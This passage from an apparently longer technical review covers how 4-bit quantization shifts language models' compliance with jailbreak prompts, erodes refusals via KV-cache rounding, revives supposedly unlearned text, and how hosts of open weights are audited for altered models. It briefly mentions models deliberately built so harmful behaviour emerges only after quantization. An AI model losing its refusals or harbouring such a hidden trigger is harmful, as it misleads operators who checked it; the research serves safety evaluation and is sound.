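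The 19.4-point estimate also rests on few observations. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs on which the judge's labels differed. Only the 4-bit copy's answer was harmful in 34 of them and only the original's in nine, a difference of 4.4 points over all 562 prompts. The other 15 points come from 50 random pairs that represent the remaining 461 prompts. Of these pairs, 25 came from prompts where the judge labelled both answers harmless. Each stands for almost 16 prompts, or 2.8 points, so about five of them could account for most of the 15 points. The direction of the shift is well supported, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4 points. The plan was to label another 100 pairs if the judge agreed poorly with the human labels. It did, but Kaya didn't label them.

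Llama-3.2-3B did not shift in the forced start, but it shifted strongly towards refusal in the free start. The original complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit copy with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. Of the 67 prompts whose label changed, 54 changed towards refusal. With Llama Guard's labels, the drop was 7.2 points. The 8-bit copy's compliance rate was 1.3 points below the original's, a difference well within chance.

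Qwen3-4B had no significant shift in either setting. Its results show why Kaya kept the 400 jailbreak prompts separate from an earlier set of 200. On the earlier set, the 4-bit copy complied 10.0 points more often than the original, which looked like a clear effect. On the new prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

Failing to detect a shift is also weaker evidence that two copies behave the same than passing an equivalence test. Kaya called two copies equivalent only if the entire 90% interval for the shift lay within five points of zero. In the forced start, the 4-bit copies of Llama and Qwen3 met that standard by the judge's labels but not by the human labels, for which the intervals were too wide.

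Kaya also gave the models harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, and Llama's refusals rose from 9.5% to 15.2% in the 4-bit copy. Its refusals of plainly worded safe requests barely changed. The copy seems to have become more likely to refuse requests written in that style, without getting better at recognising harm. This comparison was not part of the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

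The shifts do not follow from a general loss of ability either. Kaya measured the probability each copy assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. In Llama's 4-bit copy, the typical probability of a token fell by about 4%, the smallest loss of the three models, yet Llama had the largest free-start shift. For Qwen2.5-3B, the loss was 13% with round-to-nearest and 23% with MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, but MXFP4 did not change the rate of harmful replies in the forced start.

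### Errors of the same size in other patterns

Rounding to 4 bits changes a model's weights by about 9%. Any change that large might make Qwen2.5-3B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less so. To test this, Kaya built copies with other errors of the same size, and others with half or twice the rounding error. The table shows how each error changes the weight of 0.23 from the earlier example, and how far the copy's behaviour moved in the setting where rounding had shifted that model's behaviour.

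| Copy | The weight 0.23 becomes | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | 0.20 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | 0.215 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | 0.17 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | 0.26 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, three copies | 0.23 plus another weight's error | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three copies | 0.23 plus a random number | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

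A simple approximation helps to interpret these numbers. If $e_i$ is the error in weight $i$, and $g_i$ is how strongly the rate of compliance responds to that weight, then for small errors

$$\text{shift} \approx \sum_i g_i\, e_i.$$

The sum changes sign if every error is reversed and halves if every error is halved. Shuffling gives each weight another weight's error, so the products mostly cancel and the sum can be positive or negative. If a model instead shifted the same way under any disturbance, the mirrored and random copies would all shift in the same direction as the real copy.

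The results largely fit the approximation. The shift grew almost in proportion to the error, and the mirrored copies shifted in the opposite direction. Neither mirrored copy on its own differed significantly from its original, but each differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy. The six random copies shifted by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, both compatible with zero. Kaya therefore attributes both shifts to the specific pattern of the rounding error.

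The results for Llama are less clear. Its three shuffled copies all became less compliant, by an average of 4.8 points, which is nearly half the real shift. Up to a third of the real shift appears to keep its sign when the error is reversed, so there may also be some general tendency towards refusal.

The phrase "specific to the rounding error" also doesn't mean that rounding is worse than random noise. One noisy copy of Llama complied 6.5 points more often than the original, and one shuffled copy complied 7.3 points less often. Kaya's intervals account for chance differences between prompts, but not for testing only six random errors. The six Llama results have a standard deviation of about five points, and the real quantized copy is less than two standard deviations from their average, so another random error of the same size might well have matched it. For Qwen2.5-3B the gap is nearly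 three standard deviations. The experiment gives good evidence that the size of an error does not determine the direction of the shift, so one quantized copy's shift is not a reliable guide to another's.

In the copy of Llama with half the error, the typical probability of a token fell by only 0.5%. Someone checking the quantized model by its likelihood would probably miss a change that small, even though the copy's compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

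Other formats gave different results. AWQ shifted Qwen2.5-3B's rate by 4.8 points, about as much as plain rounding did, but did not shift Llama's. GPTQ lowered Llama's rate by 5.2 points, and it failed so badly on Qwen2.5-3B that Kaya excluded the copy. Q4_K_M shifted neither model's rate significantly, although it changed 15.8% of Qwen's labels and 11.5% of Llama's. Q4_K_M's larger size doesn't explain why Qwen's rate didn't shift significantly, since round-to-nearest in groups of 32 also uses 5 bits per weight and shifted that rate by 4.1 points.

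Changes in the models' internal vectors did not reliably predict whether a copy would become more compliant. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in these vectors. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit error pushed the vectors away from refusal, as one would expect, but adding random noise to a copy pushed them almost as far without making it significantly more compliant.

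Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise testing each 4-bit copy against its original. That test should cover more than refusals. The MXFP4 copy of Qwen2.5-3B looked harmless in the forced start, but in 10.5% of its replies to benign prompts it failed to end its turn and invented the user's next message.

These results come from three models of 3 to 4 billion weights and mostly from one family of quantization software. The study's author was the only human labeller. The free-start results have no human labels and depend on a judge model that undercounted harm where Kaya could check it. The judge was a 4-bit copy from the same family as one of the models it judged.

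### Why audits disagree

Other audits of quantized models have reached conflicting conclusions. *Q-resafe* (2025), which also proposes a repair method, reports that every technique it tested weakened safety. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that the ranking of methods depended on the model. They asked the models 1,067 sensitive questions and had a judge model count the safe replies. Five linguists rated some of the replies, and the judge agreed with them 92% of the time.

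| Safe replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves the most influential weights unrounded, was the best of the three methods for Llama and the worst for Mistral. Kaya, who counts 66 quantized variants in this audit, reports that no method was consistently safest.

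*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest changes. It covers 51 combinations of model and format, with six models of up to 7 billion weights. By a judge model's labels, the refusal rate changed by as much as 57 points in AWQ copies and 51 in GPTQ copies. It changed by at most 3 points in the six Q4_K_M copies, though one of them still failed the study's overall safety check. In a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, a direct count of refusals showed a drop of 68 points while a standard score for text quality rose by 8, so a company that tested only quality would have approved the copy.

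Kaya and Kadadekar both tested Llama-3.2-3B, and their results conflict. In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 23 and 21 points less often than the original. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ copy refused about as often as the original, and the GPTQ copy refused more. Part of the reason may be that two AWQ copies of the same model can have different weights, because different sample text, settings or software produce different rounding errors. Kaya's results suggest that different errors can push the same model in different directions. The two studies also used different prompts, so their figures can't show how much each factor contributed.

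Whether a test finds a shift can depend on the type of prompt alone. In Kaya's study, Qwen2.5-3B shifted only when its reply had a forced start, and Llama only when it generated the opening itself. An audit that used only one of these prompt types would have missed the shift in one of the models.

The measured refusal rate also depends on the scoring method. For Kadadekar's Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, a keyword search and the judge model gave rates 65 points apart. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, studied this problem in eight models of under 2 billion weights. They express the measured change as the true change plus any change in the scoring method's error. If a detector misses the same share of refusals in both copies, it can only make an effect look smaller, but if it misses a larger share after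 quantization, it can show an effect that doesn't exist.

Abbas and colleagues' first keyword list missed refusals from one family of models because it didn't recognise a curly apostrophe. With a corrected list, refusals fell by 4.7 points at 4 bits. Using a sample of replies labelled by two people, they estimate that 2.6 of those points were new harmful answers, 1.0 were replies that neither refused nor did harm, and 1.1 were refusals that the corrected list missed. This estimate assumes that replies which the automatic tools label alike are equally likely to be harmful in both copies. If such replies were 2.6 points less likely to be harmful at 4 bits, the increase in harm would disappear, and the sample is too small to rule that out. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues point out in *Silent Alarm* (2026) that when a model judges the replies, measured attack rates also depend on which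 judge a study uses and where it sets the threshold for harm.

Some safety tests don't measure refusal. SafetyBench, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions about what is safe. Kharinaev and colleagues ran it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which other researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. The modified model's average score was 73.9%, the same as the original's, although its share of safe replies to open questions had fallen from 93% to 63%. This result weakens the argument in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses SafetyBench scores as evidence that quantization erodes safety training. The best existing quantization method that Wee, Kim and colleagues tested lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 62.6% to 57.5% when both the weights and the numbers passing between layers were at 4 bits. The drop shows that the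 model chose worse answers, but not whether it would refuse less.

"8-bit" can refer to different operations. Kaya's 8-bit copies had only their weights rounded. Abbas and colleagues used LLM.int8(), a common option that also rounds the numbers passing between layers. One of their models, SmolLM2-1.7B, refused about 10 percentage points more often with it. The extra rounding also magnified the effect of batching. When they shuffled 520 prompts, which changed the composition of each batch, 92% of the model's replies stayed the same at 16 bits and only 4% at 8 bits. The labels of 35 replies changed, 15 in one direction and 20 in the other, and the increase in refusals was almost the same in both orders. An audit that compares individual answers under LLM.int8() will therefore count some effects of batching as effects of quantization.

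### Larger models and longer problems

The refusal audits described here that quantize a model's weights only cover models with up to about 8 billion weights, so they provide little evidence about the large models that companies serve. Dutta and colleagues found that flips became rarer as models grew, but 3 to 8% of Llama-2-70B's answers still flipped at 4 bits. Answers to problems that take several steps were less stable. Among the larger models they tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 12 to 30% of answers flipped with 8-bit or 4-bit rounding, compared with 2 to 4% on simple trivia questions. This fits the earlier observation that a small disturbance has more chances to change the outcome of a long answer.

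Two 4-bit copies of the same model can disagree with each other just as much. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares copies made with GPTQ and AWQ. On GSM8K, the two copies of Qwen2.5-7B differed in accuracy by only 0.6 points, but on 17.7% of the problems one copy was right and the other was wrong. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, that share was 29.4%, and accuracy differed by 9.7 points.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) provides some evidence about refusals in somewhat larger models, though it rounded the KV cache and left the weights alone. Mistral-Small-24B refused 98.1% of harmful requests with the ordinary cache and 98.5% with a 4-bit one. Mixtral-8x7B refused 72.7% with either cache, but with the 4-bit cache it complied with about a tenth of the requests it had refused with the ordinary one.

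## Trained behaviour that is lost when numbers are rounded

Developers sometimes train a finished model to lose something it has learned, such as a copyrighted book or a person's private details. This technique, called unlearning, makes small changes to the existing weights, which costs far less than training a new model without the material. Rounding the result to 4 bits can bring the material back. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and that their 4-bit copies had 83% of it. Rounding to 4 bits brought material back with five of the six unlearning methods and left recall unchanged with the sixth, whereas Kaya's chat models shifted in either direction when rounded.

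### What the 4-bit copies remembered

Zhang and colleagues started with two 7-billion-weight models from MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning. One was further trained on recent BBC news articles and the other on the Harry Potter novels, in each case material that was absent from the model's earlier training. MUSE also supplies models that were never trained on the material, for comparison.

The study tested six unlearning methods. Gradient ascent reverses training to make each token of the unwanted text less probable. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does much the same but keeps the model closer to the original. After either method was used alone, the model scored zero on questions about related material it was supposed to keep. The other four methods add a constraint, either continuing to train the model on the material it should keep or penalizing changes in its token probabilities on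 that material.

To test recall, the researchers gave each model the start of a passage from the novels and scored, from 0 to 100, how closely its continuation matched the real text.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
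| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent, penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding to 8 bits changed almost nothing, but at 4 bits three of the constrained models could again recite much of the text. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ gave nearly the same results as plain rounding. Rounding to 4 bits also reversed the side effects of unlearning. Gradient ascent with the penalty had left the news model scoring 23.1 on the material it was meant to keep, but its 4-bit copy scored 45.8, close to the 48.2 of a 4-bit copy of the original model.

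Zhang and colleagues say that 89% of the knowledge returned for gradient ascent with the penalty. That is 75.6 divided by 85.3, the score of the 4-bit original, but the figure is 76% when compared with the original at full precision. A later table in the same paper gives this model a full-precision score of 23.8 instead of 13.0, and also has higher scores for both constrained NPO models. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but it is large in both tables.

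### What rounding does to a small change

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to how little unlearning changes the weights. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was 0.00001 in their unlearning runs and peaked at thirty times that in the original training of Llama-3-8B. When a weight barely moves, its old and new values usually round to the same 4-bit level, so the 4-bit copy of the unlearned model closely resembles that of the original. An 8-bit format has much finer levels, so more of the changes survive rounding.

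The paper goes too far when it says that a change "must exceed the quantization step size" to have any effect. Suppose the levels are 0.1 apart and training raises every weight by 0.01. A weight that goes from 0.23 to 0.24 rounds to 0.2 both times. But one that goes from 0.245 to 0.255 crosses the midpoint at 0.25, and its rounded value jumps from 0.2 to 0.3. If the weights lie evenly between the midpoints, about nine in ten stay on the same level and the tenth moves by a full step. The average change is

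$$\frac{9}{10} \times 0 + \frac{1}{10} \times 0.1 = 0.01,$$

exactly what training put in. Rounding has preserved the average but spread it very unevenly. The standard deviation of the changes is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{10} \times 0.1^2 - 0.01^2} = 0.03,$$

three times the change itself. At 8 bits the levels would be about 0.006 apart, so every weight would move by one or two levels, and the standard deviation would be only about a quarter of the change.

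The trained change is hard to see in any single weight of a 4-bit copy, but a model's behaviour depends on many weights together. In the approximation used earlier for Kaya's results, the effect on behaviour is a sum over all the weights. If a million weights matter equally and training moves each by 0.01 in the direction that suppresses the text, the changes add up to 10,000. Rounding errors of 0.03 per weight with random signs mostly cancel and typically add up to about 30. By this reasoning, the unlearning should survive almost intact, even if the trained changes were ten times smaller. But the approximation holds only for small errors, and 4-bit rounding may be too coarse.

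The experiments also suggest that the small size of the changes is not the whole explanation. Gradient ascent alone used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data as the constrained methods. If rounding erased changes of that size, the 4-bit copy of the model trained with gradient ascent alone would recite the novels too, but it scored zero. The original models are a better test, because they learned the news articles and the novels at that same learning rate, in five passes. Their 4-bit copies should then have lost the material, yet the score for the novels fell only from 99.8 to 85.3. The score for the news articles fell more, from 58.4 to 34.2, but stayed above the 18.5 scored by a 4-bit model that had never seen them.

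Training runs with equal learning rates can still change the weights by different total amounts, because steps can reinforce one another or cancel out. A constraint that pulls against the forgetting probably makes them cancel more often. But the results also fit another explanation, in which constrained unlearning may suppress the text only just enough to pass the test and leave a sturdier memory underneath, so that almost any large enough disturbance restores the text. Kaya's method could separate the two explanations by testing whether random noise as large as the rounding error also brings the text back. If it did, the unlearning would be fragile in general, and the loss would not depend on weights returning to their old levels. The paper's main experiments have no such control.

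Under either explanation, testing a released unlearned model at full precision can't show that the material is gone from the 4-bit copies other people will make. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* notes earlier research showing that someone can also deliberately build a model whose harmful behaviour appears only after quantization.

### Rounding the stored context

A model can lose trained behaviour when the server rounds its KV cache, even if its weights are unchanged. Operators round the cache to save memory, because it grows as a conversation gets longer. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested the effect in twelve scenarios. In each, the user asks an innocent question, receives a scripted helpful answer, and then makes a harmful request. With the ordinary cache, Qwen-2.5-7B refused eight of the twelve requests and Mistral-7B refused six. With a 4-bit cache,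 Qwen complied with six of the eight it had refused, while Mistral still refused all six it had refused before.

The result for Mistral is weak evidence that the model is unaffected, because there were so few scenarios. The study also gave the models 520 harmful requests as single messages, and the 4-bit cache turned 15.2% of Mistral's refusals into compliance. At that rate, a model would keep all six refusals 37% of the time by chance. The single-message test also contradicts the paper's claim that longer conversations make the problem worse, because Qwen lost 90.3% of its refusals on single messages and 75% in the scenarios.

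The paper attributes the difference between the models to where in the network refusal is located. To locate it, the researchers rounded only one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits. In Qwen, rounding the first layer reversed 68.8% of refusals. In Mistral, rounding the most sensitive layer reversed 34.2%, and rounding any one of 12 of its 32 layers reversed more than a tenth. On this account, Qwen's refusals depend on a narrow part of the network, so damage there removes them, whereas Mistral's draw on many layers, so some of the signal gets through. A further experiment supports the account for Qwen. Keeping the first two layers' cache at 16 bits and the rest at 4 reduced the loss of refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%.

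Concentration alone doesn't predict which models are at risk. Llama-3.1-8B has only three layers that reverse more than a tenth of refusals, and Gemma-2-9B has none, yet with a 4-bit cache they lost only 0.8% and 0.2% of their refusals. Mistral, which has twelve such layers, lost much more. The researchers therefore also looked at how the numbers within a layer share their rounding levels. Suppose one entry of a stored vector ranges over 150 units and another over 5. If both share 16 evenly spaced levels, the levels are 10 units apart, and nearly all the variation in the second entry is lost. Giving each entry its own levels fixes this, but it helps less with behaviour that depends on the wide-ranging entries, which the shared levels already represented fairly well.

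The paper turns this idea into a diagnostic called per-channel reduction, which it calculates at the most sensitive layer:

$$\text{PCR} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusals lost with separate levels}}{\text{refusals lost with shared levels}}.$$

A high PCR means that separate levels prevent most of the lost refusals. Gemma's PCR is 100% and Qwen's is 54.5%. Gemma's figure is based on at most three lost refusals, but it correctly predicted the result with a 2-bit cache, where Gemma lost 92.0% of its refusals under ordinary rounding and 2.7% when each group of 64 entries had its own levels. PCR is a less reliable guide to how much a better method will help. DeepSeek-7B had a PCR of 87.5%, yet KIVI, which rounds keys with separate levels, prevented only 22% of its losses at 2 bits.

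A more basic problem with the account of Qwen is that the damage went far beyond refusals. With a 6-bit cache, the share of formatting instructions it followed fell from 69.5% to 16.8%, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose 1,803-fold. An operator who measured perplexity would have noticed the damage. The model seems to have largely stopped working, rather than just lost its training to refuse.

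Mistral is the better example of a loss that ordinary checks miss, since its perplexity at 4 bits was only 3% higher. But the 15.2% includes only refusals that turned into compliance, without subtracting compliance that turned into refusal, so Mistral's overall refusal rate may have changed less. Mixtral's overall rate did not change, as the previous section mentioned.

The problem also occurs in ordinary serving software. In vLLM, storing the cache in an 8-bit floating-point format reversed 30.3% of Qwen's refusals when the format had two fraction bits and 7.1% when it had three, compared with 0.2% for an 8-bit format with evenly spaced levels. An operator who assumes that every 8-bit format keeps behaviour nearly identical could choose one that doesn't.

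### Preserving the behaviour

Several groups have tried to preserve trained behaviour during quantization. The table shows one or two results for each method, along with its main measured drawback.

| Method | What it preserved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Larger unlearning steps in selected parts of the model (Zhang and colleagues) | 4-bit recall of the novels fell from 75.6 to 16.4 | 4-bit score on material to keep fell from 51.3 to 35.5 |
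| First two layers' cache at 16 bits (*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*) | Qwen's lost refusals fell from 90.3% to 1.9% | 7% more cache memory |
| Separate levels for each 64 cache entries (same paper) | Mistral's lost refusals fell from 15.2% to 7.3% | About 3% more cache memory |
| Alignment term in the quantization objective (Wee and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench instead of 57.5%; the original scored 62.6% | 26 minutes of processing instead of 22, for Llama-2-7B |

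Zhang and colleagues' method raises the learning rate tenfold but changes only the parts of the network that respond most strongly to the unwanted text. It stopped the 4-bit copies from reproducing the novels, but did not always remove their knowledge of the contents. With NPO and the penalty, the 4-bit copy scored 36.9 on questions about the novels, slightly higher than the 34.2 it scored without the method. When used with gradient ascent and continued training, the method reduced the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2 as a side effect. Zhang and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the settings.

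The two cache methods add little overhead, but an operator has to know which one works for a given model. Using separate rounding levels for each group of 64 entries hardly helped Qwen, which still lost 88.2% of its refusals, but for Mistral it worked better than keeping any tested set of layers at 16 bits. Keeping more layers at 16 bits isn't always better. Qwen lost 0.6% of its refusals with the first three layers at 16 bits, and 5.8% with the first four. The full diagnosis takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model. A quicker measure is to put an instruction to refuse harmful requests at the start of the prompt. With a 4-bit cache, this cut Mistral's losses from 15.2% to 0.6%, but Qwen's only fell to 79.9%, because the server also rounds the stored form of the instruction.

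Wee and colleagues intervene during the quantization itself. Many methods adjust the model beforehand so that the quantized version's output stays close to the original's. Their version minimises

$$D_{\text{chat}} - 0.75 \times D_{\text{base}},$$

where $D_{\text{chat}}$ measures how far the quantized model's token probabilities are from those of the finished chat model, and $D_{\text{base}}$ how far they are from those of the earlier model that had no chat or safety training. The first term covers the 500 tokens the chat model considers most likely, and the second covers the 500 on which the two reference models differ most. The quantized model is thus pulled towards the chat model and pushed away from its untrained predecessor. The method needs no harmful examples, only 128 samples of Wikipedia text, so it protects the effects of later training in general and doesn't single out refusals.

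On Llama-3.1-8B, the new term recovered about half of what the best existing method had lost. But on Qwen2-7B, it raised the score only from 66.5% to 66.8%, while average accuracy on eleven general tests fell by 0.6 points. Like the earlier SafetyBench results, these scores don't measure refusals.

Q-resafe instead repairs a model after quantization. Wee and colleagues object that it requires specially prepared data and works only when some weights stay at higher precision, which reduces the memory saved. Their own method competes with Q-resafe, but their six baselines don't include it, so their results don't show which method preserves more of the trained behaviour.

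A developer can also prepare the model before anyone quantizes it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, start with ordinary safety training and add a short second stage that tests the model under disturbance. The program shifts the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\beta$ in a random direction $v$, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the training loss $f$ (the error that training tries to reduce) at the two points:

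$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

It then moves the weights a little against $g$, towards the side with the lower loss. Repeating this many times reduces the average loss in the neighbourhood of $\theta$, so the training favours weights that still work when slightly disturbed. Doing all the safety training this way would be slow, so Liu and colleagues use it only at the end, and only on the layers where noise or quantization does the most harm. They report better robustness with "modest training overhead".

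Their proof that a single step helps assumes that ordinary training has fully converged, and it concerns random noise. Rounding error is a fixed pattern, and in Kaya's experiments it shifted compliance far more than random noise did on average. A model trained to withstand the average disturbance could still be vulnerable to the specific rounding error its 4-bit format produces.

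## One set of open weights served by many companies

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can run the model and sell access to it. Many customers have little choice but to buy access, because large models need expensive hardware. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) notes that the deployment guide for Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, calls for at least 16 GPUs to serve its 8-bit weights with long prompts. The customer sends a prompt with the model's name and gets text back, but cannot see what produced it. The host may have quantized the weights, used an outdated template or substituted a cheaper model. Hosts of the same model also differ in ways customers can see, such as speed and the length of text they accept, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026).

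Two companies that run the same unaltered weights on different chips will often return different texts, so a mismatch alone doesn't show that either company changed the model. An outsider has to work out whether the differences are larger than rounding and random sampling would produce.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard statistical problem. They collected random completions of the same prompts from a host and from a trusted copy of the weights, then tested whether both sets could come from the same distribution. Their measure counts the positions at which two completions of a prompt have the same token:

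$$D = m_{\text{ref}} + m_{\text{host}} - 2\,m_{\text{between}}.$$

Here $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the average count for two completions from the trusted copy, $m_{\text{host}}$ for two from the host, and $m_{\text{between}}$ for one from each. If the sources are alike, the three averages are about equal and $D$ is near zero. If two of the host's completions match at 20 of 50 positions on average, while the other two averages are both 6, then $D$ is 6 + 20 − 12 = 14, because the host's completions resemble one another too much. The test also repeatedly draws two samples from the trusted copy and compares them, which shows how large $D$ gets by chance.

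In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten completions per prompt, the test detected quantized and watermarked copies with a median probability of 77.4%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much worse at distinguishing FP16 from FP32, which most customers would consider an advantage. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

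In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each one model as offered by one company), covering four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's original weights run at both FP32 and FP16. The test had a false-alarm rate of 1% per endpoint, so fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and their outputs varied less than those from the original weights. Three Perplexity samples that continued a passage about a book of interviews all gave the same publisher and year, while these details varied in samples from the original weights. By the study's distance measure, Perplexity's Llama-3-8B was as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

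A flagged endpoint isn't necessarily worse. Across pairs of endpoints, $D$ accounted for only 39% of the variation in how far their programming scores differed. Passing also doesn't show that the weights are unaltered. Together passed every test, although it disclosed quantization and was one of two companies to disclose such changes. (Liang co-founded Together, as the paper discloses.) Hosts tend to return text without token numbers, so the test must compare characters, which makes it less sensitive. It then distinguished Llama-3.1-8B from Llama-3.1-70B only 75% of the time.

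*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow" APIs, unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one of them, the supposed GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions on mathematics and science questions.

### Tool calls to Kimi K2

Moonshot AI tested the hosts of its model after users complained about tool calls, which are a model's structured instructions to other software, such as to run a search. The company's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those of the official service. It measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as the official service does, and whether the calls have the required format.

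For the first measure, let $a$ be the number of requests on which both copies call a tool, $b$ the number on which only the host's copy does, and $c$ the number on which only the official one does. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}.$$

The official service doesn't score 100% against itself, because the sampling is random. Repeated runs of the K2 0905 version averaged 84%, so Moonshot AI accepts any score above 80%. With 1,274 calls in each run, a score of 84% means that about 200 requests lead to a call only in the first run and another 200 only in the second, so about 10% of all requests change outcome even though the total number of calls stays the same.

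These are some of the results for K2 0905 from 15 November 2025:

| Host or software | Tool calls | $F_1$ against the official service | Calls in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 84% on average | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 80% or more | 100% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 80% or more | 76.0% |
| Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

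Nebius's copy made half as many tool calls as the official service and, by the formula, missed nearly 800 of the official 1,274. Chutes's copy of the newer K2 Thinking had the opposite problem. It called a tool on 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, compared with 1,958 for the official service. It scored 68.1%, not far below the 73% that Moonshot AI accepts for that model. But a copy that called a tool on every request would have scored 66%, so the score greatly understates the fault.

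vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, written by a contributor to the serving program, traces the causes of failed tool calls. It starts from a run in which only 218 calls succeeded, compared with 1,286 on the official service. Most of the failures came from the prompt template. vLLM ignored the setting that adds a marker to start the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, and the template then printed the list's computer notation into the prompt. It also threw away valid calls whose labels differed slightly from the expected form.

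After these faults were fixed, about 1,000 calls succeeded and $F_1$ rose to 83.6%, nearly equal to the official service's agreement with itself. The copy now called tools when it should, but over 300 calls still failed the format check, often because the model called a tool that wasn't offered in the request. Moonshot AI's own service prevents such calls by restricting which tokens the model can choose. None of the causes involved the weights or the rounding. Several hosts have format scores close to vLLM's 76%, so they may lack the same restriction. Nebius's shortage of calls looks like an effect of the missing marker, but the published figures can't confirm that.

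Moonshot AI has since replaced this test with a broader one, released with Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that many of the odd benchmark scores users had seen came from wrong sampler settings, but that gaps between hosts and the official service were still widespread. The new version first checks the settings, then tests image reading, tool calls and programming, along with long competition problems meant to expose cache faults and damage from quantization. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The company plans a public ranking of hosts.

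A label such as "4-bit" doesn't show whether a copy is faithful to the published model. According to Moonshot AI's model description, *Kimi K2.6*, the published weights are already in a 4-bit format, so a host that serves K2.6 at 4 bits hasn't altered anything.

### Replaying the host's random choices

Text comparisons need many samples because random sampling allows many legitimate answers. *DiFR* removes most of this variation by fixing the random seed, as LMSYS did to make training repeatable. An auditor who knows the seed can reproduce the random number that the sampler adds to each token's logit and work out which token a faithful copy should have picked at each position.

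The check has four steps:

1. The host answers a prompt with a seed that the auditor knows.
2. The auditor runs the prompt and the host's whole answer through a trusted copy in a single pass, which is faster than generating text. Each prediction follows the host's own earlier tokens, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.
3. At each position, the auditor adds the seeded random numbers to the trusted copy's logits and finds the winner. The score for that position is the margin by which the winner beats the token the host returned, or zero if they are the same token.
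4. The auditor caps extreme margins, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold. The threshold comes from runs of known faithful copies on different chips.

Suppose the trusted copy gives "know" a logit of 20.00 and "have" 19.88, and the random numbers are 0.30 and 0.40. The totals are 20.30 and 20.28, so the trusted copy picks "know". A host that returned "have" gets a score of 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A host that returned a token with a total of 17.30 gets a score of 3.

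In faithful runs of Llama-3.1-8B, about one token in a thousand had a margin above 0.15. In a 4-bit copy, one in a hundred had a margin above 1. More than 90% of the 4-bit copy's tokens matched exactly, so the method has to average over hundreds of tokens.

The next table gives detection results for Qwen3-30B, the hardest of the three models tested. Its faithful runs included both A100 and H200 chips. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The calculation only counts thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of faithful batches.

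| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
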